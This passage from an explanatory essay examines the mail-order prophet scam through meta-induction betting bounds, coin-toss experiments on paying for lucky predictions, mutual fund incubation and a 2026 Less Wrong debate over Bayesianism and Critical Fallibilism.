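For example, the customer could bet up to $1 at even odds on the seller's prediction each month for 100 months. She compares two methods, betting the whole dollar on his tip every month and not betting at all. She gives each method a weight, and the fraction of the dollar she bets is the first method's share of the total weight. The weights start equal, so she first bets 50 cents. Each correct tip multiplies the ratio of the first weight to the second by 1.125, and each wrong tip divides it by 1.125.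 If the first six tips are correct, the ratio is about 2 to 1, so she bets 67 cents.

This resembles Bayes' rule, but it is slower and more forgiving, since a wrong tip lowers the seller's odds without reducing them to zero.

Her regret is the amount by which she ends up behind the better of her two methods. A standard theorem puts a limit on it. If she can bet up to $1 in each of *T* months and chooses between *N* methods, her regret is at most

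√(2 × *T* × ln *N*) dollars

where ln is the natural logarithm and she sets the size of her adjustments to suit *T* and *N*. With two methods and 100 months, the limit is $11.77. One of the methods is not betting, so she can't lose more than $11.77 in total, no matter what the seller does or how he does it.

### Sellers who are right until you trust them

A customer who follows the seller whenever he has a good record has no such protection. Suppose she bets $1 only when he has been right more often than wrong. If he is right whenever she isn't betting and wrong whenever she is, he is right half the time and she loses every bet. Schurz calls methods like this deceivers. A seller who uses one is a more flexible version of the seller who is right until you pay, because he can win back her trust and betray it again.

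The table compares three customers over 100 months. The deceiver gives a wrong tip whenever a customer bets more than 50 cents, and a correct tip otherwise.

| Seller | Always bets $1 | Bets $1 when he has been right more than wrong | Weighted bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | +$100 | +$99 | +$93.86 |
| Right six times, then always wrong | −$88 | −$1 | −$6.31 |
| Deceiver | −$100 | −$50 | −$1.47 |

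Against the deceiver, the weighted customer wins 50 cents one month and loses about 53 cents the next. The deceiver can hurt her only by being wrong when she trusts him, but she never trusts him much more than his record justifies, and each wrong tip lowers her next bet. Feldbacher-Escamilla describes this as a blind spot in the best deceiver's strategy.

The protection works only if she can trust him partially. If she must buy either the whole tip or nothing, a deceiver who can predict her decision can fool her every time. She can prevent this by choosing at random, buying with probability equal to his share of the weight. The guarantee then holds on average, as long as the seller can't learn her choice before he writes.

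She also needs time and a limit on her bets. The next table shows how slowly the guarantee becomes useful.

| Months | Most she can fall behind in total | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | $3.12 | 45 cents |
| 100 | $11.77 | 12 cents |
| 1,000 | $37.23 | 4 cents |
| 10,000 | $118 | 1 cent |

At one letter a month, the last row would take more than 800 years. Over the seven letters in the Less Wrong question, she could lose nearly half of the most she could have bet. The seller's fee is an additional loss, unless she counts it as part of each bet. If he sends six free tips and then asks for her life savings in a single payment, the theorem gives her no protection, because it assumes no month's bet is much larger than the others.

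If she followed 999 sellers and also allowed for not betting, her limit over 100 months would rise only from $11.77 to about $37, and she would be guaranteed to finish within that amount of whichever seller did best. But this guarantee compares her only with the methods she has. That matters less to her than to the astronomer, since she can always keep her money. An astronomer in 1901 who used meta-induction would have predicted Mercury's orbit about as well as the best available method, but would still have lacked Einstein's theory.

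## Do people pay after a lucky run?

In 2011 and 2012, Powdthavee and Riyanto ran a laboratory version of the mail-order prophet scheme with 378 students in Thailand and Singapore. They tested whether people would pay for predictions of fair coin tosses (*Would you pay for transparently useless advice?*, 2014).

Each student started with 100 tokens in Thailand or 300 in Singapore, and bet at least 10 of them on each of five tosses. A correct bet paid back double the stake. Fifty tokens were worth one Singapore dollar. The students supplied the coins, and a different student tossed the coin in each round.

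Every student also had five numbered envelopes, each containing a prediction for one toss. They could pay 10 tokens to open an envelope before betting, or open it for free after the toss. They did not know that the experimenters had split the predictions so that about half would be right in each round, however the coins landed. Twenty-three students saw four correct predictions in a row.

Fifty-five students bought the first prediction, before seeing any results. Powdthavee and Riyanto left them out of the main analysis because they might have misunderstood the set-up or already believed that coins are predictable. Among the other 323, about 9 percent bought a prediction after one success and 43 percent after four. (The paper's appendix lists 10 buyers out of 22, or 45 percent.) Only 1 to 4 percent bought after mixed results. After four failures, 17 percent bought one, and these buyers tended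 to bet against it.

Depending on the round, between 72 and 89 percent of buyers bet as the envelope advised, and in the last three rounds buyers staked at least a quarter more than other students. Scores on a probability test made no clear difference to how much a run affected them. When asked why they had bought, students gave reasons such as "The past predictions were correct."

The last group had only 22 people, so the true share of buyers could plausibly be anywhere from about 27 to 65 percent. The upward trend is better established, and it appeared again in a larger experiment in 2024.

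At a fixed price of 10 tokens, though, the free predictions would not have helped a seller. In total, 55 students bought without seeing a track record, while 23 bought after one success, 18 after two, 14 after three and 10 after four. Students who saw a longer run were more willing to buy, but there were fewer of them, as in the earlier calculation of a seller's takings. The seller could perhaps have charged the last few more than 10 tokens, but the experiment did not test how much they would pay.

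### Was it irrational to buy?

Powdthavee and Riyanto call this "irrational learning". They assume that students who did not buy the first prediction correctly believed at first that the predictions were useless. But not buying shows only that a student thought the prediction was worth less than its price of 10 tokens.

Suppose she plans to stake 100 tokens. Without the envelope, she breaks even on average. If she thinks there is a probability *q* that the envelope is certain to be right, and that otherwise it is a guess, following it gains her 100*q* tokens on average, so the 10-token price is worth paying if *q* is at least 10 percent.

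Four successes multiply her odds by 16. To reach 10 percent, or odds of 1 to 9, she must have started with odds of 1 to 144, which is a prior of about 0.7 percent. The table compares the prior she would need to reach 10 percent after each run with how many students bought. All rows except the first exclude the 55 students who bought in the first round.

| Correct predictions seen | Students with that record | Bought the next one | Prior needed if she stakes 100 tokens |
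|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 378 | 55 (15%) | 10% |
| 1 | 160 | 14 (9%) | 5.3% |
| 2 | 81 | 14 (17%) | 2.7% |
| 3 | 42 | 13 (31%) | 1.4% |
| 4 | 22 | 10 (45%) | 0.7% |

After the first round, more students buy as the necessary prior falls, as would happen if they were Bayesians with different priors. The necessary prior also depends on the stake. Someone betting 20 tokens would need to be 50 percent sure of the envelope, which requires a prior of about 6 percent even after four successes. Someone betting the minimum of 10 could never come out ahead by buying.

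For a fair coin, 0.7 percent is a very generous prior for genuine foresight, about 7,000 times the one in a million used in earlier examples. The imperfect randomness of real coins does little to justify that prior. *Fair coins tend to land on the same side they started* (2025) reports a slight bias in 350,757 tosses, but whoever sealed the envelopes could not have known which side would be facing up when a student tossed the coin.

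However, the student doesn't have to believe in foresight. She only has to think there is about one chance in 145 that the experimenters can make their predictions come true, perhaps because the people tossing the coins are helping them. A trick that controlled the coin would make the next prediction worth buying, whereas a trick in the mail-order scheme usually makes the next prediction worthless.

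Powdthavee and Riyanto admit that some students may have thought the experimenters were "up to something". They found little sign of this in the buyers' stated reasons, but a buyer who suspected a trick could also sensibly have answered "The past predictions were correct". A prior of 0.7 percent doesn't seem absurd for a student who finds five sealed predictions taped to her desk, so buying after four successes doesn't by itself show that she reasoned badly.

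The first-round purchases are harder to justify. Of the 31 buyers whose first prediction came true, only nine bought the second. If they had thought a prediction was worth 10 tokens before seeing any evidence, a success should have made them more willing to pay, unless they now planned to bet much less. Some of them probably bought the first prediction out of curiosity or confusion.

Roberts, Hastie and Todorov (2025), in *People calibrate future expectations to past performance when predicting transparently random events*, avoided the problem of mysterious envelopes by having people make their own guesses. More than 12,000 participants each guessed the results of five coin tosses, with real coins in two of the five experiments and virtual ones in the rest. They then said how many of another 20 tosses they expected to guess correctly. The answer should have been 10 regardless of their earlier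 results, but each extra correct guess raised their answer by between 0.67 and 1.2, depending on the experiment. People who knew more about probability were also influenced by their results, though less than others were in two of the three experiments that tested this.

The luckiest participants often expected only slightly more than 10 correct guesses out of 20. A student staking 100 tokens would need to expect at least 11 to justify paying 10 tokens for each prediction, so many of these participants would not have been confident enough to buy. A Bayesian with a tiny prior for clairvoyance would also expect slightly more than 10 after a lucky run. The unlucky participants' answers are stranger, because they fell further below 10. Anyone who really expects to guess wrong more than half the time can do better by reversing every guess.

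### Why a short run seems so impressive

Powdthavee and Riyanto's students treated the coins and the envelopes differently. After two heads in a row, they were 31 percentage points less likely to bet on heads. This is the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a chance run is due to end. But after a run of correct predictions, many of them expected the next one to be correct too. Psychologists call this the hot hand fallacy when the run doesn't come from skill.

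In 2010, the economists Matthew Rabin and Dimitri Vayanos proposed a model in which the first mistake leads to the second. It starts from people's tendency to expect even a small sample to look like the population it comes from. Someone who makes this mistake expects a lucky guesser to start getting things wrong very soon. If he keeps guessing right, she concludes too quickly that he has skill.

Rabin had illustrated the mistake in an earlier model by imagining that people treat luck like drawing balls from an urn without putting them back. Suppose a customer thinks of a guesser's results as ten balls, five marked "right" and five marked "wrong". She would put his chance of getting four right in a row at

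5/10 × 4/9 × 3/8 × 2/7 = 1/42

The true chance is 1/16, so she will multiply the odds of foresight by 42 when she should multiply them by 16. With a prior of one in 1,000, four successes would leave her 4 percent sure of foresight, when she should be 1.6 percent sure. She has used Bayes' rule correctly but with the wrong likelihood for luck. This mistake also lowers the prior she needs before buying with a 100-token stake from 0.7 percent to about 0.26 percent.

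In Rabin and Vayanos's model, people over-infer skill only if they are unsure whether skill is involved. Powdthavee and Riyanto present their results as evidence that people over-infer skill even when they know that only luck is involved. But they did not ask students how sure they were of this before the first toss. Someone who was certain, with a prior for foresight of exactly zero, would not have changed her mind after any number of correct predictions, whether she was a Bayesian or reasoned as in the model.

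Other experiments have found that people pay to follow someone with a lucky record. In a 2010 study by Jürgen Huber, Michael Kirchler and Thomas Stöckl, which Powdthavee and Riyanto describe, participants could bet on computerised coin tosses themselves, pay an "expert" to choose for them, or take a risk-free option. The experts chose at random, but participants who used them preferred those with a successful record. The study's design weakens this as evidence of a mistake. The experimenters presented the task as an investment, which may have suggested that skill mattered, and charged participants extra when they first hired an expert, which gave them a reason to stay with the same one.

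*Hot hand and gambler's fallacy in teams* (Stöckl, Huber and colleagues, 2015) found that groups relied less than individuals on useless expert advice, although discussing their decisions did not make them less prone to the two fallacies overall. Brandts, Guillén and colleagues (2016) let people pay to move their bet from one player to another who had done better at guessing five coin tosses, and found a strong bias towards the more successful player.

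How much a record impresses people also depends on what they think produced it. Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025), in *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, showed 900 people identical records of eight successes and failures. Some participants thought they were seeing a person's stock predictions, others an AI model's, and others the results of dice rolls. Those who thought the predictions were a person's were 61 percentage points more likely to count on the next result being a success when successes outnumbered failures than when failures outnumbered successes. The difference was 56 points for the AI model and 30 for dice.

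It is sensible to think skill more likely in a forecaster than in a die, but the dice records were informative too. A roll counted as a success if it beat an unknown threshold that stayed the same throughout the record, so several successes were good evidence that the threshold was low. People made a clearer mistake about the order of the results. When the successes came late in the record, the dice group became less likely to expect another, although the order of independent rolls is not evidence about the next one.

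### Does it help to explain the trick?

In the original experiment, the students knew how the coins worked but not how the experimenters had produced the predictions. In *When Transparency Fails*, Powdthavee, Riyanto and Zhang (2024) tested whether explaining the method would put people off buying. They divided 750 students in Singapore into four groups. One group repeated the original experiment, and another did the same after seeing a diagram of how the experimenters had split the predictions. In the other two groups, one of which also saw the diagram, students who wanted a prediction donated the 10-point price to the charity CARE International.

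The table shows how many students paid or donated after seeing only correct predictions.

| Correct predictions seen | Fee | Fee, split explained | Donation | Donation, split explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 of 94 (16%) | 10 of 99 (10%) | 23 of 80 (29%) | 18 of 90 (20%) |
| 2 | 10 of 45 (22%) | 11 of 50 (22%) | 16 of 40 (40%) | 12 of 43 (28%) |
| 3 | 6 of 22 (27%) | 3 of 25 (12%) | 13 of 19 (68%) | 6 of 19 (32%) |
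| 4 | 4 of 11 (36%) | 2 of 12 (17%) | 9 of 10 (90%) | 5 of 11 (45%) |

The explanation seems to have weakened the effect of a long run. Powdthavee and colleagues compared each group with students who had paid the ordinary fee and seen mixed results. After three successes, students in the ordinary fee group were 18 percentage points more likely to buy. With the explanation, the increase was about 6 points, too small to distinguish from zero. (The paper's text gives −0.3 points, but the component figures add up to 5.9.) With both the explanation and the donation, the increase was 23.5 points.

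These results are less conclusive than Powdthavee and colleagues suggest. An effect that is clear in one group and unclear in another may still be the same size in both. When they tested directly whether the explanation changed the effect of a successful run, they found no statistically significant difference in any round. After two successes, students who had seen the diagram were just as likely to buy as those who had not.

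Those purchases are the best evidence of a mistake in either experiment. Merely suspecting a split would not lower a student's belief in foresight much, just as it would not for the mail-order customer. But a student who believes the diagram knows there was a split, so she knows that the next prediction is useless however many have come true. Yet 11 of the 50 students who saw the diagram and then two successes paid for a third prediction. Some may have doubted the explanation or paid the 20 Singapore cents for fun.

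The students who did not see the diagram had more reason to trust the predictions. Powdthavee and colleagues say they withheld all information about where the predictions came from, but their instructions for the ordinary group refer once to "the expert's prediction". A student who noticed this might reasonably have assigned a higher prior to foresight, or at least to some hidden method.

Powdthavee and colleagues suggest that donations made such a difference because people hoped a good deed would keep their luck going, which psychologists call karmic investment. They think it less likely that success had simply put people in a generous mood, because donors also followed the predictions and placed larger bets.

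A simpler explanation is that students get some value from the donation itself. If a student values giving 10 points to charity as much as keeping 8, the prediction has a net cost to her of 2 points. With a stake of 100, she then needs to be only 2 percent sure of the envelope instead of 10 percent, so a short run could persuade many more people to donate. This doesn't explain why a run would matter to people who had seen the diagram, but the evidence that it mattered more to donors than to buyers is weak. If the two groups were equally willing to pay, chance would still produce a gap in the donors' favor at least as large as the one observed, 5 of 11 donors against 2 of 12 buyers, about 15 percent of the time.

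*When Transparency Fails* seems to have appeared only as a discussion paper so far, and no other team appears to have repeated the experiment.

### Paying for lucky records in real markets

People also pay for luck outside the laboratory. Powdthavee and colleagues cite a 2014 study of a Chinese lottery in which players paid commission to copy the number choices of previous winners. They also say that a currency trader on Instagram sent opposite predictions to different groups of followers and then publicised only the correct ones. This is close to the mail-order scheme, but they do not say that he kept dividing the same group until a few people had seen a long run of correct predictions.

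The best market evidence comes from incubation, the practice of testing funds privately and selling only the winners. Richard Evans studied incubated American mutual funds in his 2010 paper "Mutual Fund Incubation". During incubation, these funds outperformed others by 3.5 percent on a risk-adjusted basis. They attracted more money than other funds when they opened to the public, but they then stopped outperforming.

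Powdthavee and Riyanto point out that a company with no skill could get similar results by filling its funds with randomly chosen stocks and advertising the funds that happened to do well.

Investors in these funds have more reason to trust a good record than the students betting on coins did, because some fund managers may be skilled. But if investors had judged the records correctly, the funds they favoured should have kept at least some of their advantage. Either they thought skill was more common than it is, or they underestimated how easily luck could produce a good record. Evans found that researchers could remove the distortion from their data by leaving out the funds' early returns. An investor can do much the same by ignoring anything a fund earned before the public could buy it.

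## How was the question argued on Less Wrong?

Max Kaye posted *Is Bayesianism Susceptible to the Mail-Order Prophet Scam?* no later than 1 April 2026, when an archiving service saved a copy. He said it is often hard to find a school of thought's best answer to a problem, and invited links to older material. He later thanked four members (michaeldickens, cole-wyeth, gavin-runeblade and thomas-castriensis).

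The replies made about ten different arguments.

| Argument | Replies |
|---|---|
| Fraud is common, or a real predictor wouldn't sell tips by post | About 6 |
| The run is a selection effect | 2 |
| Only a few people can ever see a very long run | 2 |
| She can add new hypotheses and rethink her priors | 2 |
| Some unknown trick is likelier than foresight | 1 |
| Later swindlers will meet more suspicion | 1 |
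| She should ask what process produced the letters | 1 |
| She should ask what the tip is worth, and what her belief is worth to the seller | 1 |
| Her own reasoning may contain a mistake | 1 |
| With no background knowledge, she should expect the next prediction to be right | 1 |

The first count is approximate because several people mentioned fraud in passing, and one reply appears in two rows.

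### "It's always a scam"

Most people answered that an ordinary adult already knows to distrust strangers who write about money. One commenter tells anyone who asks about a suspicious message that it is always a scam, and that they can work out how it operates later if they care.

Another commenter estimated that an unsolicited message, leaving aside marketing, surveys and requests for donations, has a 70 percent chance of being a scam. The estimate rises to 80 percent if the sender is a stranger, to 90 percent if anything about the message is odd, and to practically 100 percent if it also involves spending money now to make more later.

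These figures describe the message before any prediction has come true, and the commenter did not work out how six successes should change them. A 90 percent chance of fraud would not by itself protect the customer. If the other 10 percent of senders were all genuine predictors, and the frauds were guessing, six correct predictions would leave her about 88 percent sure of foresight. She is safe because hardly any of the other 10 percent are prophets, and most are probably banks, old acquaintances and people with the wrong address.

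The same commenter described getting a notice that a package was waiting at a nearby gas station. It was a new television that the commenter had not ordered. The commenter called the support number that came with it and was told it was a gift for opening a bank account, but did not plug it in until the bank confirmed this. This is a good way to check a stranger's story, because the stranger did not choose who confirmed it. The case is also very close to the "bank error in your favour" that Kaye asked about, and shows that an unexpected gift can be genuine.

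Nobody in the thread seems to have stated a prior for foresight and calculated the probability after six letters. One person counted frauds and genuine offers, but then admitted to using no prior. The commenter who brought up the money pump said that it fails "if you actually do the calculation", but did not do the calculation. The money pump does fail against a customer with a low prior.

One commenter replied that a Bayesian is free to choose a likelihood function that makes an honest seller less probable after a long run of correct predictions. This is mistaken. She can choose which hypotheses to consider and their prior probabilities, but once she has specified that the seller is halving a list of 64 names, her chance of seeing six correct predictions is 1 in 64. If she could adjust that figure to get the answer she wanted, the letters would not be evidence of anything.

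### What if she really knows nothing?

One commenter gave a simpler version of the problem. A screen displays either 1 or 2, chosen by an unknown process. Before each number appears, somebody passes you a note predicting it, and the first six notes are right. The commenter said that if you know nothing about the process or the person's intentions, it makes sense to expect the seventh note to be right too.

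Bayes' rule can't start from no prior at all, but there is a traditional way to represent this kind of ignorance. You treat every possible accuracy, from 0 to 100 percent, as equally likely. Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession then gives the probability that the next note will be right:

(correct notes + 1) / (all notes + 2)

After six correct notes out of six, the estimated chance that the next note will be correct is 7/8, or 87.5 percent. If the person with the notes is halving a list of viewers, the true chance is 50 percent.

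So Kaye's intuition was right about a customer with no relevant knowledge. The commenter with the television made a similar concession about a sheltered five-year-old. Both thought this mattered little for real people, who know a good deal about strangers and their motives. The first also doubted that anyone needs explicit probabilities to recognise a scam.

In *Is Bayesianism Susceptible to the Mail-Order Prophet Scam?*, ChristianKl remarks that Bayesianism "has no rules" for what someone's priors should be. This helps Kaye, perhaps more than ChristianKl intended, because if so, the customer's sensible priors must come from outside the theory. Many Bayesians accept this, though others think rationality restricts priors.

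### From stock tips to theories of knowledge

Kaye was more interested in the frontiers of knowledge than in the scam, so he soon asked how someone could use Bayesianism to choose between schools of epistemology, including Bayesianism itself.

One commenter answered that you would do it as with any other school, by starting from where you are, and did not think the probability of one's own epistemology was a useful concept. Another thought the question might be a category mistake, but was still willing to give theories of knowledge tentative probabilities.

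Kaye thought Bayesianism faced a dilemma. If it doesn't cover all knowledge, he thought it was unreliable everywhere, because you can't use it to find out what you have left out. If it does cover all knowledge, you should be able to use it to assess Bayesianism itself.

The first half of this is somewhat persuasive. A customer who has never thought of a false postmark can be 51 percent sure that the seller has foresight when she should be about 1 percent sure, and she can't detect the error from her calculation. But a theory can be incomplete and still be reliable about its own subject. A shopkeeper can't use arithmetic to find items she forgot to put on a bill, but she can still use it to add up the others correctly.

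In the best reply to Kaye, a commenter said that everybody, Bayesian or not, has to learn not to trust letters like these "for standard no free lunch reasons". No-free-lunch theorems show that no method of learning predicts better than any other on average across all possible worlds, if every world counts equally. A method can do well only if it favours some worlds over others, and a Bayesian states her preference openly in her prior. The commenter also complained that Kaye used "Bayesian" to mean someone who thinks all knowledge comes from updating, which few Bayesians believe. Kaye seems not to have answered this.

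Kaye answered a commenter who defended Bayesianism by pointing to its practical results. The commenter cited drug approval, where American regulators had recently decided to allow Bayesian statistics, and superforecasting, in which people make many probability forecasts and get a score for accuracy. Kaye did not object to Bayesian statistics, but said that people on Less Wrong apply the same language to whether ideas are true, which he considered a different matter. The commenter replied that finding out which drugs work is itself a problem in epistemology, and neither persuaded the other.

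### Which questions got an answer?

Kaye asked a great many questions, and several seem to have gone unanswered.

| Kaye's question | Response |
|---|---|
| Is there an answer that doesn't rely on good priors? | Run cheap tests, such as searching online for similar letters |
| Where do new hypotheses come from? | Rules of thumb, rough models and evolved instincts, among other things |
| Which probabilities change when you hear of a new theory? | Go back and change the prior, or split "everything else" in two |
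| What would count as evidence against Bayesianism? | A flaw in the mathematics, or repeated errors by people who use it |
| Must she allow for unknown good luck as well as unknown scams? | None |
| Can observations change a Bayesian's moral views? | None |
| Do priors have margins of error? | None |
| Can two observers who see events in different orders agree? | None |

Delays probably hindered the discussion. Moderators were holding Kaye's comments for review, and he apologised for this in at least ten of them. The comments then appeared in batches. One commenter said that proper answers to "your several replies today" would be long and that there would be no time to write them for several days.

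The discussion of new theories did make some progress. One commenter worked through Kaye's example of the astronomer in 1901 with made-up numbers. Once the evidence had ruled out Newton's law on its own and an undiscovered planet, two groups of theories remained: other versions of Newton's law and everything else. The commenter gave each group a probability of 50 percent. Kaye asked why they should be equal, and the commenter admitted there was no particular reason.

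Kaye then pointed out that the same evidence would have ruled out many of the theories in "everything else". He was right that this matters. If the two groups started out equally probable, and the evidence eliminated half of the first and nine tenths of the second, "everything else" would have a probability of about 17 percent. He also noticed that if each new theory is given half of the group's remaining probability, its probability depends on when someone happened to think of it.

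ChristianKl objected to the example for a different reason, saying that physicists at the time were not convinced by Mercury's orbit either and that Einstein did not get his Nobel Prize for relativity. But this reply was about special relativity, and Mercury's orbit is evidence for general relativity, the theory Kaye had mentioned.

The unanswered question about observers also concerned relativity. Two aliens who have never heard of the theory see the same two events in opposite orders, and Kaye said they would update in different directions. A Bayesian could reply that they should exchange reports. Both would then have the same evidence, that they saw the events in opposite orders. If they think events must have a single true order, they will conclude that somebody made a mistake. To do better, one of them has to think of relativity, so this is another case of a missing hypothesis.

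Kaye also doubted a commenter's claim that Bayesians with different priors should come to agree as they see more of the same evidence. The example of the letters supports his doubt. Two customers might give the trick the same prior as in the earlier examples, but give foresight priors of one in a million and one in a hundred. They start about one percentage point apart on foresight. After a very long run of correct predictions, the first is 1 percent sure of foresight and the second is 99 percent sure. They will agree only if they get evidence that distinguishes prophets from tricksters, such as a test on a stock the customers choose.

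On 4 April, the subject moved to the Critical Fallibilism forum, where Max (2026) started a discussion called *Some more issues with bayesianism*. Max and a user called Elliot, presumably Kaye and Temple, exchanged four posts in 45 minutes. Their discussion includes a link to Karni and Vierø's paper on reverse Bayesianism. Nobody seems to have mentioned that paper on Less Wrong, where Kaye had asked how probabilities should change when someone hears of a new theory.

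### Fifteen years of the same argument

Less Wrong users had argued about much of this before. In April 2011, Temple posted *reply to benelliott about Popper issues* as a separate discussion because the site had rejected it as too long for a comment. One person answered his complaint about theories that predict everything with 100 percent confidence by saying that they do well only until the first black swan. If one theory says every swan is white and another gives each swan a 99 percent chance of being white, 100 white swans shift the odds towards the first theory by a factor of only 2.7, and a single black swan then refutes it.

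The debates about Popper also included a money pump argument, with the roles reversed. Bayesians argued that people who don't reason with probabilities risk making inconsistent choices. They compared such people to someone who prefers vanilla ice cream to chocolate, chocolate to strawberry, and strawberry to vanilla, and who would pay to keep swapping one for another. A defender of Popper replied that he could notice the problem, criticise it and stop. A Bayesian objected that it was far from clear what counts as a valid criticism, and that one could always invent a criticism to match whatever a Bayesian would do.

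In 2026 it was the Popperian who asked whether his opponents could lose money, and Bayesians replied that the customer could notice the problem and revise her hypotheses. Kaye asked where the new hypotheses would come from. The same question applies to the criticisms in the earlier debate, and neither side had a method for producing the right idea when it was needed.

Less Wrong users answered Temple in 2011, sometimes impatiently, although Kaye said that they had barely engaged with Temple's criticisms in more than a decade. When Temple said that moral values are open to objective criticism, one user told him that he kept asserting this without evidence. Kaye raised morality again in 2026 and got no answer.

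Others argued about whether anybody holds the view critics attack. Responding to nostalgebraist's *bayes a kinda sorta masterpost* (2017), one commenter called "strong Bayesianism" a straw man that Yudkowsky had already dealt with. Yudkowsky's essay contrasted people who see statistics as a box of tools with people who see probability theory as a law. On the second view, you may use any method, but probability theory explains why it works when it does. Another commenter pointed out that nostalgebraist's post was older than Yudkowsky's essay.

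Richard Ngo argued against the second view in *Against strong bayesianism*. He compared the ideal Bayesian to Blockhead, Ned Block's imaginary machine, which is just a giant table of the best response to every possible situation. Blockhead would behave perfectly for a million years, but nobody would study it to learn how to think, because nobody could build anything like it. Ngo thought the ideal Bayesian might be a similarly poor guide.

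The same disagreement came up in Kaye's thread. One commenter said that an ideal Bayesian would give some probability to every consistent hypothesis up to a certain length, and that there are only finitely many. But there are about 10¹⁴³ ways to fill 100 characters with letters and spaces, so the customer can't search through them all for the hypothesis that the postmark is false. In reply to a similar appeal to the ideal, Kaye said that a theory of knowledge has to work for fallible people in a "noisy, dirty, perplexing place".

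Ngo returned to the subject in 2024 with "Why I'm not a Bayesian". His main objection was that Bayesians give probabilities to statements that are either true or false, whereas many useful statements, such as "the Earth is a sphere", are only roughly true. This has little bearing on the mail-order prophet, whose predictions about whether XYZ will close the month up are either true or false, but it matters more for a seller who makes a vague prediction, such as that XYZ is entering a testing month. Ngo's support for degrees of truth also puts him at odds with Critical Fallibilism, since Temple wants to get rid of degrees altogether.

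In another debate that year, Liron Shapira argued with two followers of Popper, Vaden Masrani and Ben Chugg, about whether "P(doom)" means anything. P(doom) is a person's probability that artificial intelligence will cause a catastrophe, and there is no record of past cases from which to estimate it. The prophet's customer has an easier task, because many people before her have received letters from strangers who wanted money.

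The positions hardly changed between 2011 and 2026. Kaye contributed a good example that specified the number of letters, customers and predictions, so each side's claims could be checked with arithmetic, but neither side did much of this checking.

### What would a Critical Fallibilist do with the letters?

Kaye explained his own view, Critical Fallibilism, in several replies but never applied it to the letters. He said it tells people to use ideas that achieve their goal and have no unanswered decisive criticism. It holds that arguments are not strong or weak, and that someone may be unsure but there is always a way to reach a yes or a no. When two theories contradict each other, people can use the contradiction to design a test that will refute at least one of them, and discussion should resolve most other disagreements. The school applies the same standard to itself, and Kaye said it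 had no unanswered decisive criticisms, though somebody might find one.

A commenter asked whether Critical Fallibilists never use degrees of belief. The answer was that degrees of belief can be useful for communicating with people who believe in them, but ideally everyone would choose between ideas for qualitative reasons.

The customer could use this approach to sensibly turn the seller down without needing a prior. Her goal is to make money from the seventh prediction. An obvious criticism of buying it is that the seller has not explained how its model works, or why it needs her money if the model does work. If she can't answer this criticism, she shouldn't buy, however many letters she has seen.

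But if she doesn't think of the criticism, the idea that the firm can predict XYZ will still be unrefuted after six letters, and she will be no better off than a Bayesian who hasn't considered that the letters might be a trick. The criticism would also make her reject a genuine predictor who couldn't explain his ability, or who kept his method secret for good commercial reasons.

Luck is harder for her to rule out, because even sixty correct predictions, let alone six, don't contradict the idea that the seller is guessing. To count that idea as refuted, she has to decide how improbable a run of correct guesses must be, and that threshold will need as much justification as a Bayesian's prior.

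She also has to decide what to pay. She may think the tip is a bad buy at $5,000 and a good one at a tenth of a cent. She could treat each price as a separate yes-or-no question, but to answer each one she would need some idea of how likely the tip is to be worth having.

Kaye was more interested in whether anyone would defend Bayesianism as a whole. When a commenter wrote that "we don't know anything better", Kaye called this "outright wrong" and named Popper's philosophy and Temple's as alternatives. He also claimed that nobody could put forward a complete version of Bayesianism, take responsibility for it, and debate any philosopher who disagreed. His objection to the commenter was fair, since the commenter hadn't compared Bayesianism with other theories. But whether anyone will defend a theory is weak evidence of whether it is true, and Kaye didn't show that either alternative would have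 served the customer better.
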